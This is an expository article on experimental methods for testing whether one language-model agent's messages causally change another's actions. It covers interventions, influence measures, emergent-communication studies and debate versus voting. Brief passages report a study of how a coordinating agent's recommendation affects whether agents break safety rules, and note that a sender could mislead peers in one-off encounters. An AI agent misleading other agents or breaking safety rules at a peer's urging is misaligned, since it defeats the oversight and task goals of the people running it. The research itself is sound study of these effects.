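# Testing Whether Messages Between Language-Model Agents Change What They Do

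## What it means for one agent's message to change another's behavior

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action. The model takes in text and generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The surrounding program then carries out the action that text describes, such as a web search, a line of code, a move in a game or a message to another agent. Developers often run several agents together, for example to debate a question before voting on the answer, to divide a job among a planner, a coder and a critic, or to bargain on behalf of different owners.

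A message from one language-model agent to another can be clear, relevant and correct without changing what the other agent does. People who read such an exchange tend to take it for a conversation because the messages are fluent, but language models produce fluent text by default. To test whether a message had an effect, researchers remove or replace it, keep everything else the same, and check whether the other agent behaves differently. Below, the sender is the agent that produces a message, and the receiver is the agent whose behavior the message may change.

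### How a message reaches an agent

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next except what it learned in training. Anything else that affects its output must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window usually holds the agent's instructions (its prompt), the task, the agent's own earlier output, and messages from other agents. An agent therefore receives a text message when the program running the agent adds that message to its context window before the next call.

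Programs pass information between agents in several ways. An agent can write directly to one other agent or to all of them, which *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls message passing. In *AgentsNet* (2025), for example, agents are connected in a network, and in each round the program prompts every agent with the chat history, including the latest messages from its neighbors. Agents can also leave notes in a shared memory for others to find later, as *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes. In the system in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through a "blackboard" that all of them can read and write. Other systems pass the model's internal numerical states from one agent to the next instead of text, through what researchers call a latent channel.

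Because the window is limited, the program must also choose how much of the past to show. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three options: the full history, which is expensive; a summary, which may drop important details; and a retrieved selection of the most relevant messages. If a summarizer drops a sentence from a message, the receiver never sees it. To test how the receiver responds to a message, an experimenter therefore has to change it at the last point before the receiver reads it.

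### Signaling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide communication into two parts that can occur separately. Positive signaling means that the message is statistically related to something the sender has seen, believes or will do. Positive listening means that the receiver behaves differently because of the message. They studied small game-playing agents, but the distinction also applies to language models.

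Signaling and listening can each occur without the other. Suppose Ana texts her flatmate Ben every afternoon to tell him when she will be home, and her texts are accurate. Ben leaves his phone in a drawer and cooks at seven regardless, so Ana is signaling but Ben is not listening. Now suppose Ana has forgotten that she set her phone to send "home at six" every weekday, whatever her plans are. Ben has started checking his phone and has dinner ready at six because of the text. He is listening, but there is no signal, since the text is unrelated to when Ana will arrive.

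Formally, a sender shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. A receiver shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent would change its behavior from what it does when the message is blank. Lowe and colleagues call these definitions "very loose" because most agents that can communicate will meet them to some degree. In practice, tests measure how much signaling and listening there is.

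The split also helps locate failures. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), which studies agents that hold different pieces of evidence, separates three reasons for a poor joint prediction: the message omits essential information, the sender never sends the relevant evidence, or the receiver doesn't correctly use what it received. Better messages can fix the first two problems but not the third.

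### Why a transcript cannot settle the question

Suppose one agent writes that option B is the safest, and a second agent replies "good point" and picks B. The second agent may have been about to pick B anyway, and its reply doesn't show that the message persuaded it. Two agents can make the same choice without any message between them if they share an earlier influence, such as the same model, prompt, or record of past events.

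Language models often coordinate without exchanging messages. In the experiments in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 models played games that reward matching choices, with no communication. In a typical game of this kind, two players try to name the same number between 1 and 100. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but did worse where the obvious choice depended on cultural knowledge. Models from one family coordinated more than mixed groups did. A shared history can also help agents coordinate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports that in repeated games without messages, copies of one model often switch back and forth between two actions in step.

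Two agents can give the same wrong answer without communicating, so a shared mistake doesn't show that one influenced the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models that had answered the same multiple-choice questions separately. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

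A transcript can also mislead readers who study only the wording of the messages, because agents can pass information in other ways. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes trained agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what the messages contained.

### Changing the message and nothing else

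The remedy is a message intervention, which removes or replaces a message just before the receiver reads it and holds everything else fixed, including the receiver's instructions, its own evidence, the model and the sampling procedure. Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, add that the message must be the only path between the agents that changes. If the sender has also written to a shared file, that file must stay unchanged.

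When experimenters freeze the receiver's situation and vary only the message, a common cause can no longer explain a difference in behavior, because it is present in every condition. Chance still can, since the same prompt may produce different answers on different runs. Experimenters therefore need repeated runs, and they need to know how much the output varies when the message does not change. Freezing the situation also limits the measurement to a single decision, whereas in a running system that decision would change what both agents see next.

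The right replacement for a message depends on what one wants to know. One option is to remove the message and leave nothing in its place. The difference between receiving a message and receiving none is the presence effect, which is hard to interpret alone. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so blanking a message can make an agent fail even if the message held nothing useful. Such an agent would still count as a listener under their own definition of listening, which compares a message with a blank.

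A mismatched message is a genuine message that the sender wrote for a different problem, so it keeps the form of a real message but lacks the relevant content. The content effect is the difference between how the receiver behaves after the real message and after a mismatched one. The real message can also be replaced with one the receiver writes for itself, through the same channel and with the same amount of computation. This self-generated message tests whether a second agent adds anything.

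| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Real message against no message | The presence effect: everything that comes with getting a message |
| Mismatched message against no message | What a message of that form does without content about this problem |
| Real message against mismatched message | The content effect |
| Self-generated message against mismatched message | The part of the relevant content that the receiver can supply itself |
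| Real message against self-generated message | What the second agent adds |

If the outcome is a score such as accuracy, these differences add up exactly. For example, a hypothetical receiver might answer 60% of questions correctly with no message, 54% with a mismatched one, 65% with one it generated itself and 64% with the real one. The arrival of a message lowers accuracy by 6 points and the relevant content raises it by 10, for a net gain of 4. The second agent contributes nothing, since the receiver scores 1 point higher with its own message. Zhang and Emu found opposing effects of this kind in latent channels.

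In a multiple-choice test, a mismatched message, meaning one about another question, may happen to argue for the correct letter. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this on one benchmark by swapping in only messages from questions with a different answer. It also includes random messages with the same average and spread as real ones, to isolate the effect of the numerical input's size. A mismatched message removes what is specific to the current problem but may still give general help. For example, a worked solution to another arithmetic problem still shows a method for doing arithmetic. Zhang and Emu therefore include a variant with messages from a different benchmark.

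### Measuring the size of a change

Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. To detect smaller shifts, researchers compare the receiver's probabilities of choosing each action, most often with one of two measures. In an invented example that illustrates both, a sender uses two messages equally often. The receiver chooses action A with probability 0.9 after the first message and 0.3 after the second, and otherwise chooses B.

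Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the action. The unit of uncertainty is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. In general, the uncertainty (or entropy) H of a choice is −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each. Someone who does not know which message went out expects A with probability 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, and this gives an uncertainty of 0.971 bits. Someone who knows the message faces 0.469 bits after the first and 0.881 after the second, or 0.675 on average. The mutual information is the difference:

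0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296, or about 0.30 bits.

Jensen-Shannon divergence starts from a different place. It takes two probability distributions, here the receiver's choices after each message, and measures how far each lies from the midpoint between them. The distance of a distribution P from the midpoint M is Σ P log₂(P/M). The midpoint gives A a probability of 0.6, so the two distances are:

- first message: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.326
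- second message: 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.4) = 0.265

Their average is again 0.296 bits. The divergence ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they share no options.

The two results agree because the messages are equally likely. The midpoint is then what an observer who does not know the message would expect, so the two formulas are the same. If the sender used the first message nine times out of ten, the mutual information would drop to about 0.12 bits, because the message would seldom be in doubt. The divergence would stay at 0.30, because the receiver would still react to each message in the same way. Both quantities are called "causal influence of communication" when computed from interventions. Lowe and colleagues compute it as mutual information, and Zhang and Emu compute it as Jensen-Shannon divergence.

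The words "from interventions" matter because the receiver's choices can correlate with the messages without being influenced by them. Suppose that half of all problems favor A. On those problems, the sender writes the first message and the receiver, which ignores it, picks A with probability 0.9. On the other half, the sender writes the second message and the receiver, still ignoring it, picks A with probability 0.3. A log of these runs also yields 0.30 bits, but swapping the messages leaves the receiver's probabilities unchanged, so the measured effect is zero.

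*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) estimates the mutual information between a receiver's action and the most frequent symbol in the message it got. An estimate from limited data is rarely exactly zero, so the paper repeats the calculation with whole message streams shuffled among runs to account for chance. But the measurement is observational, and in repeated play, a record of earlier rounds that both agents can see could still produce part of the association.

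### Four questions with separate answers

Experiments on communicating agents test whether behavior changes, whether the message's content causes the change, whether the change helps, and whether a second agent was needed. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Comparing runs with the real message to runs with no message shows whether the message changes behavior, provided the difference is larger than the variation between identical runs. Testing whether the content matters requires a comparison with the mismatched message or a finer change to the original. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reversed a message's conclusion but kept its cited evidence and step-by-step format, and the receiver's answer tended to follow the new conclusion. Changing only the final answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion had a significant effect in four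 of the nine cases tested, so for some receivers and tasks the stated conclusion is enough to change the answer.

A receiver that follows conclusions will also follow bad ones, so influence and benefit need to be measured separately. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, had three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answer medical exam questions independently. They froze these first answers, then let each copy revise, either alone or after seeing another copy's answer or full reasoning. Receivers that started out wrong and were paired with a correct sender corrected themselves 7% of the time with no message, 39% with the answer alone and 80% with the full reasoning. Receivers that started out right and were paired with a wrong sender kept their answer 98%, 80% and 42% of the time in the same three conditions.

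On questions that at least one copy had missed, sending full reasoning instead of no message changed 86 of 720 revisions from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong. Some of those changes would probably occur between any two runs, but the correction and preservation rates leave little doubt that the messages had a large effect. Because the gains and losses nearly cancel, estimated accuracy on the whole test was almost the same, at 70.9% with full reasoning and 70.3% with no message.

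Whether a second agent was needed depends a good deal on what each agent knows. If the sender has read a document that the receiver has not, the receiver cannot replace the sender's message with one it generates itself. If both are given the same problem, the sender can offer only a different attempt, which helps less when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. On Li and colleagues' medical questions, when both copies of the model had started out wrong, the receiver reached the right answer about 0.5% of the time after reading the other's full reasoning, compared with 2.5% after reconsidering alone.

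## Game-playing agents that signal without listening

Researchers first developed these tests on agents far simpler than language models. The agents were small neural networks that started with random settings and no language. They learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. If such agents' symbols come to follow a regular pattern, the pattern did not necessarily develop because it helped them communicate. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages followed a clear pattern, then showed that the messages had almost no effect on the agents that received them.

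### The game

The agents played matrix games, in which two players each pick an action and a table called a payoff matrix gives each player's reward for that pair of actions. Lowe and colleagues used 2x2 games, in which each player has two actions, as well as 4x4 and 8x8 games. The players' interests only partly overlapped.

One player, picked at random, sent the other a one-symbol message. The other player replied with one symbol, and then both acted at the same time. The messages had no direct effect on the rewards. The players had 4 symbols to choose from in 2x2 games, 6 in 4x4 games and 10 in 8x8 games. Each player could see both players' payoffs.

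Each agent was a network with two shared layers that processed the payoffs and any message received. Separate output layers then used the result to choose an action and a symbol.

Lowe and colleagues first kept the payoffs the same in every round, and no signaling developed. Each agent settled on one action in games with some common interest and cycled through its actions in games of pure conflict. A likely reason for the lack of signaling is that an agent facing the same game every time can adapt to its opponent directly and has little use for messages. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round to make the opponent harder to predict.

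### Three measures built from one formula

The three measures that matter most here are all forms of mutual information, but they differ in whose action they use and where the probabilities come from.

Speaker consistency (SC) compares an agent's message with that same agent's next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all actions a and messages m. The probability p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sent m and then did a. SC is zero if an agent's messages don't help predict its actions. SC measures only positive signaling because the formula doesn't include the receiver.

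Instantaneous coordination (IC) uses the same formula but pairs one agent's message with the other agent's action. It is meant to measure listening, but it relies on observed games, so a common cause of the message and the action can produce a high value without any listening. It also pools all games, which can hide real listening.

Lowe and colleagues show the second problem with a counterexample. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully, the payoffs are random, and the receiver always makes the best reply. In some games the best reply to "I will play 1" is to play 1, and in others it is to play 2. The receiver depends on the message every time. Over many games, though, it plays 1 and 2 equally often after each announcement, so IC is zero.

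The causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids both problems by working within one game at a time. The experimenter holds the game fixed, feeds the receiver every possible message in turn, and records its action probabilities. The formula is again the one for SC, but with

p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) × π₂(m | o₂)

Here π₁ is the receiver's probability of taking action a given its observation o₁ and the message m, and π₂ is the sender's probability of sending m given its own observation o₂. The result is averaged over many games. Lowe and colleagues call this "one-step" CIC because it covers only the receiver's next action. In the counterexample, if the sender is equally likely to announce either action in a given game, the message fully determines the receiver's reply and CIC is log 2, or one bit.

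The CIC formula weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it, so CIC is zero when the sender always sends the same message in a given game, even if the receiver would react strongly to a different one.

### Messages that predicted actions and changed nothing

With random payoffs, the agents appeared to communicate. In 2x2 games, SC averaged 0.202 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.001 for messages picked at random. The maximum with two actions is ln 2, or 0.693, so the messages carried substantial information about the sender's next move. When Lowe and colleagues plotted the learned behavior of one pair, one agent was clearly announcing its action.

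They then trained new agents with scrambled messages. Each agent still chose a symbol, but the other agent received a random one in its place. Nothing an agent sent could affect its partner, so agents had nothing to gain from signaling. SC was almost the same as before.

| Speaker consistency after training | 2x2 games | 4x4 games | 8x8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
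| Received messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards did not depend on the messages either. In 2x2 games the agents earned an average of 1.43 per game with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones, and the differences in larger games were just as small.

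CIC tests the receivers directly, but the published values need careful interpretation. Lowe and colleagues report an average CIC of 1.408 in 2x2 games. This cannot be an ordinary mutual information, which never exceeds 0.693 when there are two actions. They also list a minimum for each game size, which they describe as the value when changing the message has no effect: 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the number of available symbols in each case, but by the printed formula a message with no effect should have a CIC of zero.

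The paper does not explain the discrepancy. One mistake that would produce exactly these minima is weighting all symbols equally and omitting p(m) from the numerator, which adds the logarithm of the number of symbols to every result. Whatever the cause, the relevant measure is the distance above the minimum, which averaged 0.022 in 2x2 games, 0.005 in 4x4 games and less than 0.001 in 8x8 games. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3%, 97.9% and 99.9% of games respectively. Roughly one in ten 2x2 games was above that cutoff, so agents may have listened a little in the smallest games, but this did not raise their rewards.

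### Where the pattern came from

Lowe and colleagues attribute the useless messages' ability to predict the sender's actions to the layers that produce both messages and actions. To choose well, the network has to arrange its internal values so that games calling for different actions fall in different regions, which the action layer can separate with a linear boundary. The message layer also draws linear boundaries through these values, so even with random settings it will tend to assign different symbols to different actions.

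Two results in the table support this account. SC remained high when the message layer received no training, and it fell sharply when separate networks produced the actions and messages. Lowe and colleagues write that SC disappeared completely in the second case, which slightly overstates the result. In 4x4 games it was still 0.124, compared with 0.008 for random messages, so the shared layers may not fully explain SC in those games.

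Lowe and colleagues investigated why the receivers did not use accurate information about their opponents. They trained additional networks, called probes, to predict the opponent's action, some with the opponent's message and some without it. The message made little difference to the probes' accuracy. Each agent could already see both sets of payoffs and work out roughly what its opponent would do, so the message was redundant.

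The same pattern appeared when the agents played repeatedly with a memory of the last five rounds. Lowe and colleagues suspect it could arise whenever an agent's actions and messages share layers, though they do not claim it will be common. In a language-model agent, the message and the action share far more than a few layers, since a single model usually produces both. The agent's message also normally stays in its context window when it acts. If an agent announces a plan and then carries it out, that shows the agent is consistent, but it is no evidence that any other agent used the announcement.

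Inspecting the receiver's connection weights is also not enough to show whether messages affect it. If all the weights from the message input were zero, the message could have no effect. But in these agents, those weights were about as large as the weights from the payoffs, and the messages still had almost no effect.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how strongly a higher reward indicates communication. Lowe and colleagues consider it sufficient evidence if agents trained with a channel earn more than agents trained without one. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious, because a channel also adds capacity to the network, which might help it learn even if the messages carry no information. Training with scrambled messages is a useful control because it keeps the extra capacity but removes the information.

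Researchers continued to use observational measures after this work. For example, *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. Such a classifier could also be accurate when the agent ignores the messages, if a common cause influences both the messages and the actions.

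### Rewarding agents for influence

Influence can also serve as a training goal. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of CIC at about the same time as Lowe and colleagues and paid agents for achieving it. Agent k earns an influence reward c on top of what it earns in the game:

c = Σ D_KL [ p(aʲ | mᵏ, sʲ) ‖ p(aʲ | sʲ) ]

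The sum runs over every other agent j. The first distribution is j's action probabilities in situation sʲ after k's actual message. The second is the average of j's probabilities over the messages k might have sent. D_KL is the distance Σ P log(P/M) from the previous section. Each term, averaged over k's possible messages, equals the mutual information between k's message and j's action, so an agent rewarded this way has an incentive to increase it.

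The experiments used two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the group picks them too quickly. At each step every agent sent one symbol, which the others received at the next step. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose symbols, while the part that chose actions learned only from the rewards for apples and the penalties from fines. Jaques and colleagues argue that a receiver therefore has no reason to respond to a message unless responding helps it earn more.

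For most of training, agents given the influence reward collected more as a group than agents with the same channel but no such reward. At the end, their collective reward was 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for a standard learning method. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone.

An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and instantaneous coordination was high only when measured over those steps alone. Averaging over a whole run can therefore make a channel look nearly useless even if a few of its messages matter a lot.

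Jaques and colleagues also found that agents that were influenced more tended to earn higher rewards. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information, which may well be right. The correlation could also arise because some settings produce agents that are better at everything, including using messages. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled others would lose its influence. In a single encounter, a sender could mislead others without having any later influence to lose.

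A later experiment shows that the influence reward does not always produce communication. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of two agents an image of a handwritten digit. The sender could send one of 20 symbols, and the receiver had to give the sum of the two digits. They ran each training method 50 times and counted a run as successful if its average reward passed 0.2, twice the maximum possible without communication. None of the 50 runs that rewarded the sender for influence succeeded, and neither did any of the 50 runs with no extra incentive.

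Eccles and colleagues suggest this is because an influence reward does not push the sender to use different symbols for different digits. The symbol that changes a given receiver's behavior the most is the same whichever digit the sender has seen. An incentive for the sender to use different symbols for different digits succeeded in 98% of runs. An incentive for the receiver to act differently depending on the message succeeded in 88%, and the two together succeeded in all 50 runs.

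Eccles and colleagues intervened directly on the messages in their second game, in which one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. They let trained pairs play for 100 steps, then replaced every message with the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel. In a typical pair, the receiver reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone, so the symbol was changing what the receiver did.

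### Stricter definitions of listening

Lowe and colleagues' definition of listening compares a message only with a blank, so an agent that always turns left when a message arrives, regardless of its content, would count as listening.

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, define listening in a way that can exclude such agents. A receiver listens "with sensitivity s" if its response to the message it received differs from its response to at least s other possible messages. The agent that always turns left has a sensitivity of 1, because only the blank would change its behavior. A sensitivity of 2 or more requires it to distinguish between actual messages. Cope and Schoots also tighten the definition of signaling, by asking whether a message depends on a particular observation after accounting for everything else the sender has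 seen and done.

Eccles and colleagues extend CIC over time. Their version asks how much all of the sender's earlier messages, taken together, reduce uncertainty about the receiver's current action:

CIC = H(a | history without messages) − H(a | history with messages)

H is the entropy of the action. Estimating the first term requires knowing how the receiver would behave without messages. They replace the messages with zeros and train the receiver's network to match the receiver's average behavior when given that input. Otherwise, the network might react to the zeros arbitrarily.

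An agent whose behavior is measurably more influenced by messages is not necessarily listening better. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, object to training agents on one-step CIC because it favors receivers that change course at every message, so that messages become "merely commands". A person who hears a useful fact may act on it much later, or may reasonably do nothing. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky propose instead that if the sender is as reliable as the receiver's own senses, the receiver should act the same after being told a fact as after observing it. This standard sets a target for how much a message should change behavior, and the target can be zero.

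### What has to change for language models

The logic of these tests carries over to language-model agents, but much of the procedure does not.

With 4 or 10 symbols, an experimenter can try every possible message. This is impossible with text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of just 20 tokens. Lowe and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed drawing a small sample of messages from the sender instead. The result then depends partly on which messages are drawn. Ten messages drawn from a language model in the same situation may all give the same advice in different words, in which case swapping one for another will show little effect even if the receiver always follows the advice. Zhang and Emu avoid this by using mismatched messages of roughly matched length, and *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* avoids it by reversing conclusions, but each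 result applies only to the kind of replacement used.

The problem with blank messages is also harder to avoid with language models. Eccles and colleagues could train their network to handle zeros, but experimenters usually test language models without further training. If a prompt introduces a colleague's report and then leaves it blank, the model may respond to the omission itself. Removing the introduction as well changes the instructions. Recent experiments therefore use several replacements side by side. Lorè and colleagues include both unrelated filler text and filler formatted as if it came from the partner.

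*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages affect whether agents break safety rules, takes 959 saved runs, each stopped after a coordinating agent has written its recommendation, and continues each one in five ways. The agent that has to act receives the original message, a masked message, neutral text with the same number of words, the message under a different sender's name, or the message only after it has committed to its action. Changing the name tests whether the source matters apart from the content. A message that arrives after the agent has committed cannot influence that action, so this condition serves as a check on the experiment. For 192 of the runs, the study also repeats the original prompt twice, unchanged, to measure how much the behavior varies by chance. The researchers designed this part of the study after seeing some earlier results, so it is best read as exploratory.

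Another limitation is that one-step CIC covers only the next action, which was enough for single-round games. A language-model agent may receive a warning about a file at the start of a job and not open the file until thirty steps later. The warning can still affect the agent as long as it remains in the context window, but a test of the next action would miss that effect. Experimenters can instead continue the whole run with and without the message. The two versions soon diverge, however, so separating the message's effect from ordinary variation takes many more repetitions. Experimenters also can no longer tell which later step the message affected directly.

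CIC also requires the receiver's action probabilities, which researchers can read directly from a small network of their own. They can do something similar with an open language model. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) scores each candidate answer by the log probability that the receiving model assigns it. Companies that offer models only through an online service may not provide these probabilities. Even if they do, a model that writes out its reasoning first may reach different actions through different chains of reasoning, and the probabilities after one chain do not give the overall probability of each action.

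An experimenter can fall back on running the same prompt many times and counting the actions, but small effects take many runs to detect. If a receiver picks an action about half the time, each condition needs around 800 runs for a difference of 5 percentage points to be twice its standard error. For agents that cannot inspect each other, Jaques and colleagues instead had each agent learn to predict what the others would do. They had to limit the influence reward to moments when the other agent was in view, because the predictions were less reliable otherwise. Predictions from a model trained to stand in for a closed language model could also be unreliable.

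The last difference is that language models can already use language. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that agents in the older experiments learn their codes together from scratch, while language-model agents start from large pretrained models. Researchers can therefore test a channel without first training the agents with it, so the channel cannot appear useful merely because it helped them learn.

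For small game-playing agents, the open question was whether the symbols had come to mean anything to the receiver. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to exchange symbols about photographs of everyday objects and then did nearly as well with images of random noise, which suggests that their symbols were never words for objects. A language model can interpret an English sentence from the outset, and almost any text added to its context will shift its probabilities a little, so it is easy to show that a message has some effect. A more informative test is whether the receiver's behavior changes in the direction that the content calls for, and by about as much as if the receiver had found the same information itself.

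## Debate compared with a vote taken without any messages

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. A majority vote usually decides the final answer. Debates often produce more accurate answers than one model alone, but a vote can raise accuracy even if the agents never read each other's answers. To find out what the messages add, researchers compare the debate's result with a vote on the agents' initial answers.

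### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed debate as a way to reduce false claims and faulty reasoning. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The program gives the same question to several agents, often copies of one model. Each agent answers without seeing the others. Copies can give different answers because a model picks its words partly at random.
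2. The program adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's context window, along with the agent's own last answer. It asks the agent to use them as advice and answer again.
3. All the agents revise at the same time, and the program repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. The program extracts a final answer from each agent's text and picks the most common one.

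Every agent therefore both sends and receives messages. Du and colleagues tested debate on six tasks involving reasoning, factual accuracy and question answering, and found that it did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reviewed its own answer. Many later papers built on the method, for example by giving agents different roles or changing which agents read each other's messages.

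### What the vote contributes

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are, which happens 79% of the time. The group is therefore right more often than any of its members, without exchanging messages. Larger groups are more accurate still if the right answer is the one agents are most likely to give, but less accurate if a wrong answer is more likely.

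In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's advantage comes from the vote. They ran five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models, on seven benchmarks. These covered arithmetic, school math problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two responses people had preferred.

| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
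|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without messages | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote had the highest average for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) also found that extra rounds lowered accuracy on a benchmark of multi-step questions.

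The averages make debate look worse than it was on most of Qwen's benchmarks. With Qwen, the vote beat the two-round debate in arithmetic (99% to 76%) and by 5 points on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, the two-round debate matched the vote or beat it by up to 3 points. Those benchmarks had only 126 to 300 questions each, so the small differences could be due to chance. With Llama, the vote led on five of the seven benchmarks. The results support the claim that debate has no reliable advantage over a vote, but they don't show that debate is harmful on every kind of task.

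Choi and colleagues found similar results in smaller tests of larger models. Debates in which every agent read every other agent's messages scored within 2 points of the vote, both with Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks and with three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks.

How answers are extracted can also determine whether debate or a vote scores higher. Choi and colleagues told each agent to write its final answer in a fixed format, and on GSM8K the vote beat the two-round debate by 94% to 89%. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, the vote scored 67% and the debate 75%. They suggest that earlier reports of debate beating a vote may partly reflect extraction errors, in which the program fails to find the answer in a correct response and marks it wrong.

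A vote on the first answers also involves less computation than a debate, since the agents never revise. The comparison therefore measures the net effect of the whole revision stage, including changes the agents would have made without messages. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates the effect of messages from that of revision and finds that debate was no better than having agents revise alone.

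### Why accuracy can stand still while agents listen

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how agents update their beliefs. An agent keeps a count for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total. After reading the answers of its neighbors (the agents whose answers it can see), the agent adds one to the matching count for each neighbor's answer.

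Suppose the agent's count for the right answer is a, out of a total of A, so its belief in the right answer is p = a/A. It reads n neighbors, whose average belief in the right answer is q. On average, nq of them will give the right answer, so the agent's expected new belief is:

(a + nq) / (A + n)

If q equals p, this becomes (Ap + np) / (A + n), which is p, so the expected belief does not change. The belief is then a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current one.

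The condition that q equals p is essential. It holds when identical agents start with the same counts and all read each other. It can fail if some agents know more than others or if agents read different neighbors. An agent should improve on average if its neighbors know more than it does, and get worse if they know less. Even then, the group's combined belief is a martingale if all agents read each other and hold equal total counts.

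For example, suppose an agent holds a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. It reads four peers, each of which is independently right with probability 2/3. Its expected new belief is (2 + 4 × 2/3) / 7 = 2/3, the same as before. But its actual new belief depends on what the peers happen to say:

| Peers that give the right answer | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
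| 0 | 1/81 | 2/7 |
| 1 | 8/81 | 3/7 |
| 2 | 24/81 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 32/81 | 5/7 |
| 4 | 16/81 | 6/7 |

Each of the five outcomes moves the belief away from 2/3, by about 11 percentage points on average. If an experimenter replaced four right answers with four wrong ones, the agent's probability of answering correctly would fall from 86% to 29%. The mutual information between the peers' messages and the agent's answer is about 0.06 bits, so the agent counts as listening by the measures described earlier, yet its average accuracy does not improve.

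Debate can therefore fail to improve accuracy even when the agents influence each other, because helpful and harmful changes to their answers can cancel out. In contrast, the game-playing agents that Lowe and colleagues trained earned no more with messages because the messages barely affected them.

The theorem covers each agent's average accuracy, but the final vote can still get worse. In Choi and colleagues' version, each agent also counts its own last answer. If five agents start with the counts in the example and all read the same five answers, they end up with identical beliefs. A vote on their first answers is right 79% of the time. After one round of reading, each agent is still right two-thirds of the time on average, but a new vote is right about 76% of the time. The vote gets worse because agents that have read the same answers tend to be right or wrong together.

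Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this loss as a smaller effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

### How well the model fits real debates

The model makes the strong assumption that an agent adds one to its count for an answer each time it sees that answer, regardless of the reasons given. A careful proof therefore has the same weight as a guess. If real agents can recognize good reasoning, debate could do better than the theorem predicts.

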